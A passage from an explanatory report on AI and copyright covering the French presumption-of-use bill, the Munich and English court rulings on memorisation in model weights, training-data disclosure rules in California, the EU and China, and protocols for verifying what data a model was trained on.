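Opponents in the Assembly tried to narrow the presumption. *Amendement N°AC8*, by the deputy Éric Bothorel, would have limited it to works whose owners had opted out. That would still help the newspaper, but it would exclude a novelist who never opted out and whose book a developer downloaded from a pirate library. *Amendement N°AC9* (Bothorel, 2026) would have exempted developers that meet the AI Act's transparency duties, but the committee rejected it. Since those duties don't require a list of individual works, a developer could have met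 them while the newspaper still couldn't prove anything. Opponents also objected, in a further amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, that a presumption based on a mere indication departs from harmonised EU law. The Conseil d'État did not share this concern.

The French developer Mistral and the trade body AFNUM still opposed the bill in November, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). Industry groups also warned that some models might leave France, but Boero's *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (2026) notes that they named none. Electron Libre's *Presumption of use opponents still struggle to propose an alternative* reports that President Macron called the proposal "idiotic". It also notes that none of the developers explains how else a rightholder could prove use. The developers have suggested better opt-out signals, more transparency and output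 filters, but Electron Libre's *AI and Copyright* objects that these mostly prevent certain uses and don't help a judge establish past ones. Some companies want fewer restrictions. France Digitale, a start-up association, complains that the opt-out already limits European firms' access to data.

The European Parliament prefers a presumption that depends on the developer's conduct. Its resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), passed on 10 March by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions, asks the Commission to propose one for developers that do not fully meet stricter transparency duties. A developer that lost in court would also pay the rightholder's reasonable legal costs. Such a presumption would be fairer to careful developers than the French bill, because they could avoid it by disclosing what they used, but someone would have to check that the disclosure was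 complete.

The resolution does not bind the Commission. In its reply, the Commission promises to investigate ways of strengthening rightholders' position in enforcement as part of a wider look at copyright law, but it does not commit to a presumption. The French bill has gone further but is not law either. The Senate passed it unanimously in April 2026, and the Assembly's culture committee approved it without changes in June. The full Assembly did not reach it on 11 June (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026). On 18 November the committee adopted a compromise amendment (Burnod, 2026). The next day the deputies again ran out of time before reaching the bill (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026).

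## Courts that ruled on whether weights contain copies

The French bill deals with proving that a developer used a work, while two judgments from November 2025 address whether the finished model contains a copy of it. If it does, the developer may need permission to store or distribute the model, even if copying the work for training was lawful. On 4 November the English High Court held that Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI, was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. A week later the Munich Regional Court held that two of OpenAI's models contained copies of German song lyrics.

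### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including "Atemlos" and "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), records that OpenAI did not dispute having trained on the lyrics. GEMA therefore did not need membership inference to show that the lyrics were in the training data.

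GEMA's lawyers asked GPT-4 and custom chatbots based on GPT-4o for the lyrics of each song by title, then for the chorus or a particular verse. The chatbots did no web searches, so the lyrics could not have come from a page they had just retrieved. The answers contained mistakes, but the court found the lyrics clearly recognisable.

OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked these answers by trying its prompts several times and setting up the custom chatbots as experts on song lyrics. To show how far a user can lead a model, it submitted a riddle with 13 parts, such as another word for "without breath" and the product of six and six. Together, the answers gave lines from "Atemlos" and another of the songs, "36 Grad". The court thought this example helped GEMA, because the riddle supplied a clue for almost every word, whereas GEMA's questions supplied little more than a title. The judges also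 ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex, and concluded that the models had memorised them.

The judges still had to decide whether a memorised text is legally a copy. OpenAI argued that its weights reflect patterns learned from all the training data, and that probabilities for particular words arise only when a user enters a prompt. But EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", and German courts count as a copy any physical fixation that can make a work perceptible, even indirectly. The judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound, and to a kind of JPEG file that scatters the information about an image. GEMA did not have to identify which weights held each song.

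Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a critique of the ruling, objects that lawyers often treat training as a single act. A developer plainly makes copies when it collects and prepares texts, but it can delete them after training, leaving essentially a huge matrix of weights. This is a good reason to examine each stage separately, but it doesn't show that the weights contain no copy, since an MP3 file is also just a collection of numbers. A better distinction is that an MP3 player produces the same song every time, while a chatbot produces the lyrics only with some probability and often with errors.

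The court also held that the text and data mining exception covers copies made while preparing the training data, but not lyrics that stay in the model. On this reasoning, whether GEMA had opted out makes no difference to the memorised copies, though the parties had argued about it at length. OpenAI said it had found each lyric on a website that did not use robots.txt to block the crawler in question, and GEMA replied that most of those sites did reserve their rights.

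The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and its chatbot's answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI must also pay damages and disclose the extent of the copying and the revenue it earned from it.

### What was left of Getty's case

Getty's original case was much broader than the one the judge decided. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* reports that Getty accepted by trial that it had no evidence of training in the UK, so it dropped its claim about training. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* reports that Getty also dropped its claim about copied images in the outputs, after Stability had blocked the prompts concerned.

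The main copyright claim left was secondary infringement. UK law forbids people to import or deal in an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making its weights in the UK would have infringed copyright. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty did not argue that the model stored any of its photographs. By Getty's logic, if a painter illegally photocopied a picture to study it and then painted something quite different, the painting would be an infringing copy.

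The judge accepted that an "article" can be intangible, as a model is, but rejected the rest of the argument. In a passage that Wiggin (2025) quotes, she held that a model is not an infringing copy just because its developer made copies while making it. Training changes the weights, but they "do not store an infringing copy". Getty also sued under trade mark law because the model sometimes produced images with Getty's marks, but that claim depended on the images, not on what the weights contained.

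### Law or evidence

The two courts applied different legal tests. The Munich court asked whether someone could use the model to make the lyrics perceptible again, so a recognisable output could be enough to show that the model contained a copy. The English court asked whether the model was itself an infringing copy, and Getty could not rely on an output that nobody had put in evidence. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* attributes the Munich court's willingness to infer a copy from outputs to the broad German definition of reproduction.

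But the evidence probably mattered at least as much. Mondaq also notes that Getty presented nothing like GEMA's near-identical outputs from simple prompts. The Munich judges relied on those outputs to find memorisation, by comparing them with the originals. If the English judge had seen a chatbot reproduce the lyrics of "Atemlos", she might still have rejected the claim, but she would have had to explain how a model could reproduce lyrics it did not store. The English finding is weak evidence about models in general because Getty had not disputed the point about storage.

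### How many attempts it takes

Researchers can measure how readily a model produces a text. They give it the start of a passage and calculate the probability P that it continues with exactly the next n tokens:

P = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) = e^(−nℓ),

where every probability also depends on the opening text and ℓ is the loss, the same quantity that membership inference uses. On average, someone who repeats the prompt will need 1/P attempts to get the passage once. For a 95% chance of getting it at least once, they need roughly 3/P attempts if P is small. For a passage of 50 tokens, this gives:

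| Probability of each correct token | Probability of the whole passage | Average attempts needed | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | 1.7 | 4 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 13 | 38 |
| 90% | 0.52% | 194 | 580 |
| 80% | 0.0014% | about 70,000 | about 210,000 |

These probabilities are small but far higher than expected for an unfamiliar text. If each token had a 10% chance of being correct, the chance of getting 50 correct tokens would be 1 in 10^50. Extraction is therefore much better evidence than membership inference, which has to detect small differences in loss.

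The number of attempts also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how often the system chooses less probable tokens. At zero, it always chooses the most probable one, so a passage in which every correct token has a probability of 80% appears on the first attempt instead of after about 70,000. GEMA argued that the chatbot's answers varied because of how tokens were chosen, not because of the model. OpenAI replied that always choosing the most probable token could make its models worse, for example by trapping them in loops. The setting doesn't change what is in the weights, though OpenAI's point may be a good reason not to sell a chatbot with the temperature set to zero.

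Anyone who has the weights can calculate P directly, without waiting for the passage to appear, which made it feasible for Cooper and colleagues to run more than 3,000 experiments on their 200 books and 14 models. Memorisation varied with both the model and the book, so recovering a Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B is weak evidence of whether that model memorised another novel or another model memorised the same one. Cooper and colleagues criticise both sides in copyright lawsuits for sweeping claims about how much models memorise.

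With a commercial chatbot, an outsider often has to count successful attempts instead. If 200 attempts all fail, the true probability of success could still be as high as 1.5%. Counting only exact matches also misses answers like those in the GEMA case, where the judges recognised the song despite a few wrong words.

### Melodies from Suno

The same Munich chamber extended its reasoning to music in LG München I (2026), decided on 31 July. GEMA had sued Suno, an American company whose system turns text prompts into songs, over six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Conventus Law reports that Suno did not dispute training on recordings of all six, which it had taken from YouTube.

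GEMA entered the lyrics, the title and a style into Suno's system, but nothing about the melody, harmony or rhythm. The court reasoned that if the system then produced the original melody, it must have come from the model, because the same words could be set to entirely different music. Suno replied that its weights could not hold even 1% of its training data. That is plausible, but it does not answer GEMA's claim, which was only that the weights held six particular works. The court no longer required the model to contain a complete work, because audio models discard detail by design.

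GEMA had repeated identical prompts between 4 and 176 times, and the court accepted a single matching output for each work. It held that repetition does not steer the model, because the prompt, the weights and the resulting probabilities stay the same. This is correct, but more attempts also make a coincidental match more likely. If one in a million new melodies for the same lyrics happened to resemble the original closely, the chance of at least one match in 176 attempts would be about 1 in 5,700. If one in a thousand did, the chance would be 16%, which is far too high to rule out coincidence. The court's conclusion therefore depends on how distinctive the melodies are. The judges compared them note by note and refused to appoint an expert, partly because Suno had offered no other explanation for the matches.

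Authors have a specific right to control services that let people access a work whenever they choose. GEMA lost its argument based on this right because the court held that a user who may need 176 attempts to get the work does not have such access. GEMA won instead on a broader right of communication to the public.

### Whether fame helps

Extracting a long, distinctive passage from a model proves that the model contains it, but a failed attempt proves little. Claimants with famous works should therefore find it easier to win. Both Munich judgments rely on research that links memorisation to how often a work appears in the training data, and GEMA chose songs that many websites and recordings reproduce.

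Suppose a little-known songwriter's lyrics appear on only two websites. If a model has stored them but produces them just once in 2,000 attempts on average, she would have an 8% chance of finding them in 176 attempts. If it produces a hit song's lyrics once in four attempts, they would have a 94% chance of appearing within ten. The songwriter would need far more time and money than GEMA to prove that the model contains her lyrics.

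This isn't always unfair to her. Training leaves no recoverable trace of most texts, so the model probably doesn't contain her song, and if so, she should lose a claim that it does. The advantage of famous works partly reflects a real difference in what models store. That advantage is much harder to defend when the dispute is about training, because the developer may have used her song and the hit in the same way. She would then need the developer's records or a presumption like the one in the French bill. OpenAI and Suno conceded the training in the Munich cases, but a developer has little reason to concede it to someone who cannot extract anything.

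A large catalogue does not guarantee evidence. Getty is one of the world's biggest photo agencies, but it would still have needed outputs that matched particular photographs.

GEMA may find its victory hard to enforce because it relies on the chatbot's answers to show that the models contain lyrics. OpenAI told the court that current research offers no way to make a model unlearn particular content. It could retrain its models without the lyrics or buy a licence, but it could also filter the lyrics out of the chatbot's answers. GEMA's questions would then no longer show whether the models still contain them. Stability's blocking of prompts had a similar effect on Getty's claim about outputs.

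A court could get around the filter by having an expert calculate the probability of the lyrics directly from the weights. This would take little computation for nine songs, and a high probability would show that the model still contained the lyrics. A low probability would show only that the model was unlikely to produce them from the prompts the expert had tried. The expert would also need to test the right model. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4 from its German chatbot more than six months before the judgment and had already released GPT-5. In the Suno case, too, it remains to be settled during enforcement whether the order covers versions later than the two GEMA tested.

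### Appeals and the EU's Court of Justice

None of these rulings is final. In September 2026, HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* listed OpenAI's case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Hogan Lovells listed an appeal in Getty's case as pending in May. The Suno judgment was open to appeal.

The EU's Court of Justice could settle part of the question for Germany and the other member states in *Like Company v Google*, which a Hungarian court referred to it. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, alleges that Google trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers in 2023 and 2024. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, has called the reference "factually murky".

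Maciej Szpunar, the advocate general who advises the Court on the case, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release, he recommends that the judges refuse to answer the questions about training. He found no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and he does not consider training an "online use" of press articles, the use that the publisher's right covers. Chatbot answers provided evidence of training in the Munich case, but they could not do so here because Gemini can retrieve articles from the web while it answers.

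*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) also states that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. This is hard to reconcile with the Suno judgment, in which the court held that the exception does not apply at all if developers cannot prevent memorisation. But Szpunar says that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

He wants the Court to focus on articles the chatbot retrieves. Google could infringe the publisher's right if it got around a paywall, or if an answer reused an article's wording so recognisably that users no longer needed the original. Facts alone would remain free to use. A court can check much of this by comparing the article with the answer, without examining any weights.

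The opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun their deliberations. If they follow it, they will leave the national courts to decide whether a model's weights can contain a copy.

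## Training-data disclosure in California, the European Union and China

In the Hungarian case, Szpunar found no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. A publisher can rarely get such evidence unless the developer discloses it. California and the EU now require developers to publish descriptions of their training data. China instead requires them to keep records of their sources and sets limits on unlawful content, which developers and outside assessors check by sampling.

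| | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer states | General answers on 12 topics | A standard form, including main datasets and the largest scraped websites | Source records and the share of unlawful content in samples |
| Who receives it | The public | The public, though the regulator can demand more | Regulators and assessors |
| Who can compare it with the data | Nobody, unless the state investigates | The regulator, which does not check for individual works | An assessor with access to the data |

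### Twelve topics on a web page

California's AB 2013 (the number of the bill, not a year) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that Californians can use, including free ones, if the developer released or substantially changed them after the start of 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its own website. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the 12 topics, which cover

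- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- the kinds of data, the number of data points (a range is enough) and their purpose in the system
- whether the data include protected works, personal information or aggregate information about consumers
- how the developer cleaned the data, when it collected and first used them, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated.

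A developer can answer several of these questions truthfully without telling an author anything useful. Any large web crawl contains protected works and personal information, so a developer that used one can answer yes when asked about either.

The published summaries are very general. OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and lists public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, with collection starting around 2018. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lists similarly broad categories for its chatbot Grok, such as public internet data and third-party material. A newspaper can learn from these summaries that either company may have used its investigation, but not whether it did.

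General statements such as "public internet data" are also almost impossible to refute, because they are accurate whether or not the developer used the newspaper's investigation. If the developer had listed every website it used, the newspaper could look for its own name and compare the answer with its server logs. AB 2013 requires developers to give the sources or owners of their datasets, which could mean naming them, but the words "high-level" suggest that a general description is enough.

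AB 2013 doesn't provide for audits and has no penalties of its own. According to an analysis for the state legislature, the law would probably be enforced under California's general law against unfair competition, and the state's Department of Justice has requested money to monitor compliance. The state can easily show that a developer has published nothing, but it would need the developer's records to show that a published summary is false.

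### xAI's challenge in court

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint's description of AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argued that datasets are valuable because competitors don't know about them, so forcing a company to reveal them takes its property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. It also called the law too vague to follow.

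CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objects that xAI is claiming material it got from other people as its own secret. This doesn't fully answer xAI, because a selection can be secret even if the things selected are not. xAI argues similarly in its reply brief that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California responds that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish.

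The free-speech argument could affect more laws. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and a similar objection has already defeated part of a US disclosure rule on conflict minerals. xAI argues for strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, under which California would have to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, which the government can require more easily. In MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), Bonta calls this "classic commercial speech" because it helps consumers choose between AI models.

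AI researchers and two organisations supported California in a brief to the appeals court. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports their argument that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and "benchmark contamination". Benchmark contamination occurs when a developer trains a model on questions from a test later used to measure it, which inflates the model's score. These are good reasons to want information about training data, but a summary as general as xAI's or OpenAI's would reveal hardly any of these problems.

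On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. He considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not rule that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, which heard the case on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The law remains in force, and the appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief.

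California's lawyers argue that AB 2013 requires only high-level descriptions and therefore threatens no secrets. This is the state's best defence, but it may limit what the law can achieve. If the courts uphold the law for that reason, the state will have trouble later demanding the names of datasets or websites, which would let outsiders test a summary but are also the details competitors would most like to have.

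### The European form

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and it covers models with openly available weights too. The form that developers must fill in comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers all stages of training, and the required detail depends on where the data came from:

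| Origin of the data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, with a link if available, and a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rightholders | Whether there are any, and whether they are text, images, sound or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if these are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites the developer scraped | The crawlers' names, purpose and behaviour, the dates, and the largest 10% of domains by amount of content |
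| Users | Whether the developer used their data, and from which products |
| Other AI models | The names of general-purpose models on the market that generated training data |

The form requires much less detail about quantities. For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The largest collection in the middle range is 10,000 times the size of the smallest. Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, would fall in the top range, as would a model trained on ten times as much.

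A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets of its kind that the developer used. A developer that trained on 50 public text datasets of equal size would not have to name any of them, because each would make up only 2%. However, the template forbids developers from splitting a dataset to get below the threshold.

The list of domains is the most useful part for the newspaper. If its website is on the list, the developer used content from the site, though not necessarily the investigation. If the website is missing, the developer may still have used it, because the list has to cover only the top 10% of domains. Small and medium-sized companies have to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightholders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain, but developers don't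 have to answer.

The list also leaves out websites whose content the developer got through someone else's public dataset, such as Common Crawl. The developer has to name such a dataset if it is large, so the newspaper would at least know which one to search. But if the developer used only part of the dataset, it just has to describe in general terms how it chose that part.

The Commission explains these gaps as a compromise between rightholders' interests and trade secrets. For example, it asks for little about licensed data because the rightholders signed the contracts and already know about them. This is reasonable for those rightholders, but other people cannot tell from the form whether licensed data made up most of the training data or almost none.

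In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) objects more broadly that the laws in California and the EU do not reveal the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset. Developers do have to explain in the template how they respected opt-outs and removed illegal content, but only in general terms.

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before the duty began. They may leave out information that they no longer have or could retrieve only with disproportionate effort, but they must publicly state and justify the gap. A developer that kept poor records may therefore publish less than one that kept good records.

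### What the AI Office can demand

The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. Until August 2026 it could engage with them only informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Since 2 August it has had the powers that Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out:

- Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information.
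- Under Article 92 it can demand access to a model and evaluate it, or have somebody else do so.
- Under Article 93 it can order a developer to meet its duties or reduce risks, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Under Article 101 it can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The office can also fine a developer for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers or for refusing access to a model. It can therefore act on a misleading answer without first proving what the developer trained on. If a developer's reply contradicts its own training logs, the false reply is itself an offence.

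The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, within weeks of gaining the power to do so, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents developers before the office. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data summary form or had not replied to informal questions about copyright. Many of the summaries that other developers had published contained little detail. A separate set of questions concerned safety and security.

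A company that doesn't reply can expect another request, then a fine if it still refuses. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation. Cornelißen adds that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing one model from each company, but tests of what a model can do reveal little about its training data. In November, Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents. As far as is publicly known, the office has not used its powers to compare a published summary with the data behind it.

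The office could probably check the published list of the top 10% of scraped domains by asking the developer for the full list and ranking it by size. The AI Act requires most developers to keep technical documentation on where their data came from and how they selected it, and to give this to the office on request. But the Commission's notice limits the office to checking whether the developer filled in the form correctly. The office makes no "work-by-work assessment" and does not check whether particular content was in the training data. The newspaper can take its complaint about the investigation to a court or a mediator, but it faces the same problem of proof there.

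The European Commission also prefers cooperation to compulsion, and in its account of the new powers it calls technical discussions with developers "a first tool of choice". This approach is likely to produce better forms sooner than lawsuits would, but it also means that the office will often rely on what developers tell it. Mätzler mentions one possible remedy, a tool that lets whistleblowers contact the office. An engineer who knows that a dataset is missing from the form could report it, much as Wylie exposed Cambridge Analytica's false certificates.

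### Source records and samples in China

China's rules are much more specific about how to check the data. The current text is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It builds on TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. GB/T marks a recommended standard. But according to its introduction, it supports the filing and registration of services that can influence public opinion, so a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has good reason to follow it.

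The standard requires a company to keep records of the data it collects itself and bars it from collecting data that others have expressly put off limits, including web pages disallowed by robots.txt. A company that buys data must have a contract, and must obtain and review the supplier's commitments about the data's origin, with supporting material. If the supplier can't provide these, the company may not use the data. A companion standard calls for labels such as web addresses, dataset names and the names of organisations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*.

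The company must also test a random sample from every source before and after collecting its data. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use the source. The term covers 29 kinds of risk, including political ones, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, as well as pornography, discrimination, copyright infringement and violations of privacy.

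A source can be a single domain, a data supplier or an entire open-source dataset, which makes the limit easier to meet for large collections. For example, a dataset might combine 100 websites of equal size, four of which contain only unlawful material. A company that collected the sites separately would have to reject those four. But they make up only 4% of the dataset, so a company may use the whole dataset, but must filter it before training.

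An appendix describes how to assess whether a company has met these requirements. It is headed "for reference", so its numbers are recommendations. For each type of data, such as text or images, people should examine at least 4,000 randomly selected items, and at least 96% should pass. Software should check at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of what it checks should pass. Assessors should also look for collection records on at least 1,000 items that the company collected itself, and check 100 items for data that others had declared off limits.

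The standard provides these methods for companies' own assessments and for use by regulators and outside evaluators. The results do not have to be made public, unlike the summaries in California and the EU. Services must give users summary information about their models and algorithms but not a list of training data, so a Chinese newspaper would have to rely on the assessor to learn what the data included.

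### How good the sample is

Statistically, 4,000 items are enough for a good estimate of the overall share of unlawful items. The sample passes if it contains no more than 160 of them. If a fraction p of the whole collection is unlawful, the probability of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(4000, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(4000 − k), summed over k from 0 to 160,

where C(4000, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 4,000. With p = 5%, an assessor would expect 200 unlawful items, give or take a standard deviation of about 14. The limit of 160 is nearly three standard deviations below that, so the collection would pass only about 0.2% of the time.

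| Unlawful share of the whole collection | Chance that the sample passes |
|---|---|
| 3% | over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 96% |
| 4% | 52% |
| 4.5% | 7% |
| 5% | 0.2% |

The size of the collection makes almost no difference to these figures, so an honest random sample of 4,000 items can show with high confidence that less than 5% of a collection of billions of items is unlawful. Few other checks on AI models give a regulator such a clear result for so little work.

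The figures assume that the assessor draws one sample. If a company draws ten samples itself and reports only the best, a collection that is 4.5% unlawful has about a 50% chance of passing. The figures also assume that examiners can recognise unlawful items. Examiners can usually recognise pornography on sight, but they can't tell from a paragraph of text whether the author gave permission to copy it.

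The software check covers many more items, but it counts only the unlawful ones that the software recognises. If 4% of a collection is unlawful and the software finds two fifths of that, it will report 1.6% and the collection will pass. This is quite likely if the company has already filtered its data with similar software, because the unlawful items that remain are the ones that the software missed.

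A collection that passes the manual check may still contain a lot of unlawful material. At 500 tokens per item, a collection of 15 trillion tokens has 30 billion items. If 4% of them (1.2 billion) are unlawful, the collection has about an even chance of passing. If 3% (900 million) are unlawful, it will almost certainly pass.

The sample is even less useful for finding a particular item. There is about a 1 in 7.5 million chance that 4,000 random items from such a collection include one specific article. The check on opt-outs is weaker still, since it covers only 100 items. If 1% of a company's self-collected data came from websites that had prohibited collection, it would still have a 37% chance of passing. In a collection of 30 billion items, that 1% would be 300 million. The assessor would also need to know what each website's robots.txt file contained on the day of collection.

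China's written rules are strict in other respects too. Developers must obtain people's consent before training on their personal information, which is hardly possible for a crawl of the whole web. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in the introduction to its English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

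Even a perfect assessment covers only the data that the company presents. A company could train on one collection and give the assessor a cleaner one. It could also pass honestly in March, add data in April and begin training in May. The sample would still accurately represent the collection it came from, but the assessor would need separate proof that the company trained the model on that collection.

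## Proving which data or which other model a model was trained on

An assessor in China who approves a sample of training data must still take the company's word that it used the collection the sample came from. To verify this, an outsider would need to show that the company trained the model on the declared data and nothing else.

The obvious check is to repeat the training, but that could cost $46 million for a large language model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that repeated every training run would spend as much on computation as all AI developers combined. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check only parts of a training run.

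### Rerunning a sample of the training

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief may hold the same weights as the rightful owner, but only the owner has trained them. The owner can show this with a training log, which contains saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and the data used between them. A company might offer the same kind of log as proof of unlearning. The verifier picks some checkpoints, repeats the training from each one to the next, and accepts the log if the results are close enough to the saved ones.

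The results won't match exactly, because of rounding. A later version of the test therefore compares the mismatch with the distance that the weights moved. If Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are neighbouring checkpoints and Ŵᵢ is the verifier's result, then

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [½ × (‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)],

where ‖ ‖ is the length of the difference between two sets of weights. An error of 0.02 means that the two results differ by 2% of the distance covered.

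Suppose a log has 1,000 segments and the verifier reruns 20 of them at random, for about $920,000. If the company falsified a tenth of the segments, the verifier has an 88% chance of rerunning at least one of the falsified ones. If it falsified a single segment, the chance is 2%.

Jia and colleagues argued that inventing a convincing log would take at least as much computation as training the model. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), a follow-up from the same laboratory, showed that this was too optimistic. Choi and colleagues describe how a cheat can start the log from weights already close to the final ones, or make up training data that push the weights in the desired direction.

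The original standard was also too weak for a regulator. Someone who steals a model wants to avoid the expense of training, but a company that trained on pirated books might be willing to pay for a second training run to hide that fact.

### Data left out and data added

Choi and colleagues designed their protocol for this kind of opponent. Before training, the developer hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes into a seed, a number that determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one document gives a completely different seed. The developer therefore can't choose convenient initial weights, or swap in substitute batches as Thudi and colleagues did to forge unlearning logs.

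The verifier also relies on a side effect of training. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and then partly forgets it. For an item d and weights W, Choi and colleagues measure

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out items − loss on d.

M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on data item d. If the jump is missing for many items, the company probably invented the checkpoint or trained on something else. For GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, testing 1% of the data was enough to see the pattern. These tests add about 1.3% to the cost of training, or $600,000 for a $46 million run, not counting reruns.

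*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a trick that a verifier must rule out, in which a developer trains first on private data and then on the declared data. To hide this, the developer might join the beginning of an honest log to the end of the secret run. But the weights would change abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints would show no memory of the earlier data. Choi and colleagues found both signs when they simulated the trick. Averaging the two sets of weights to smooth the change didn't hide the trick, because the averaged checkpoints failed the memorisation test.

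The same test can reveal data that the developer declared but skipped. By definition, 10% of held-out items have jumps below the 10th percentile for held-out data. Suppose only 1% of the items the model trained on have jumps that small. If the developer skips half of a segment, the share of such items in the segment rises to 5.5%, the average of 1% and 10%. Dividing 5.5% by 10% gives an upper limit of 55% on the share of skipped items. In the experiments, this limit distinguished honest segments from segments with as little as 5% of the data missing.

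Undeclared added data matter more to authors and privacy regulators, and they are harder to detect. The verifier can't test for memorisation of items it doesn't know about, but it can rerun a segment of the training with only the declared data and check whether the resulting weights differ. This method detected the addition when Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one segment. A few random reruns will probably catch a company that spreads its additions over most of the run, and a large addition in one place changes the weights by a suspiciously large amount.

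A modest addition to a few segments can escape both checks, and Choi and colleagues state that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations. A single newspaper investigation among 15 trillion tokens would probably change the weights less than rounding does. The protocol could therefore support a claim that the declared dataset is substantially right, but not a claim that the model wasn't trained on the investigation.

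It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own scored attempts, and nobody can hash data that don't exist yet. The verifier also needs the company's data, weights and code, plus hardware similar enough to repeat the company's calculations.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and secured chips

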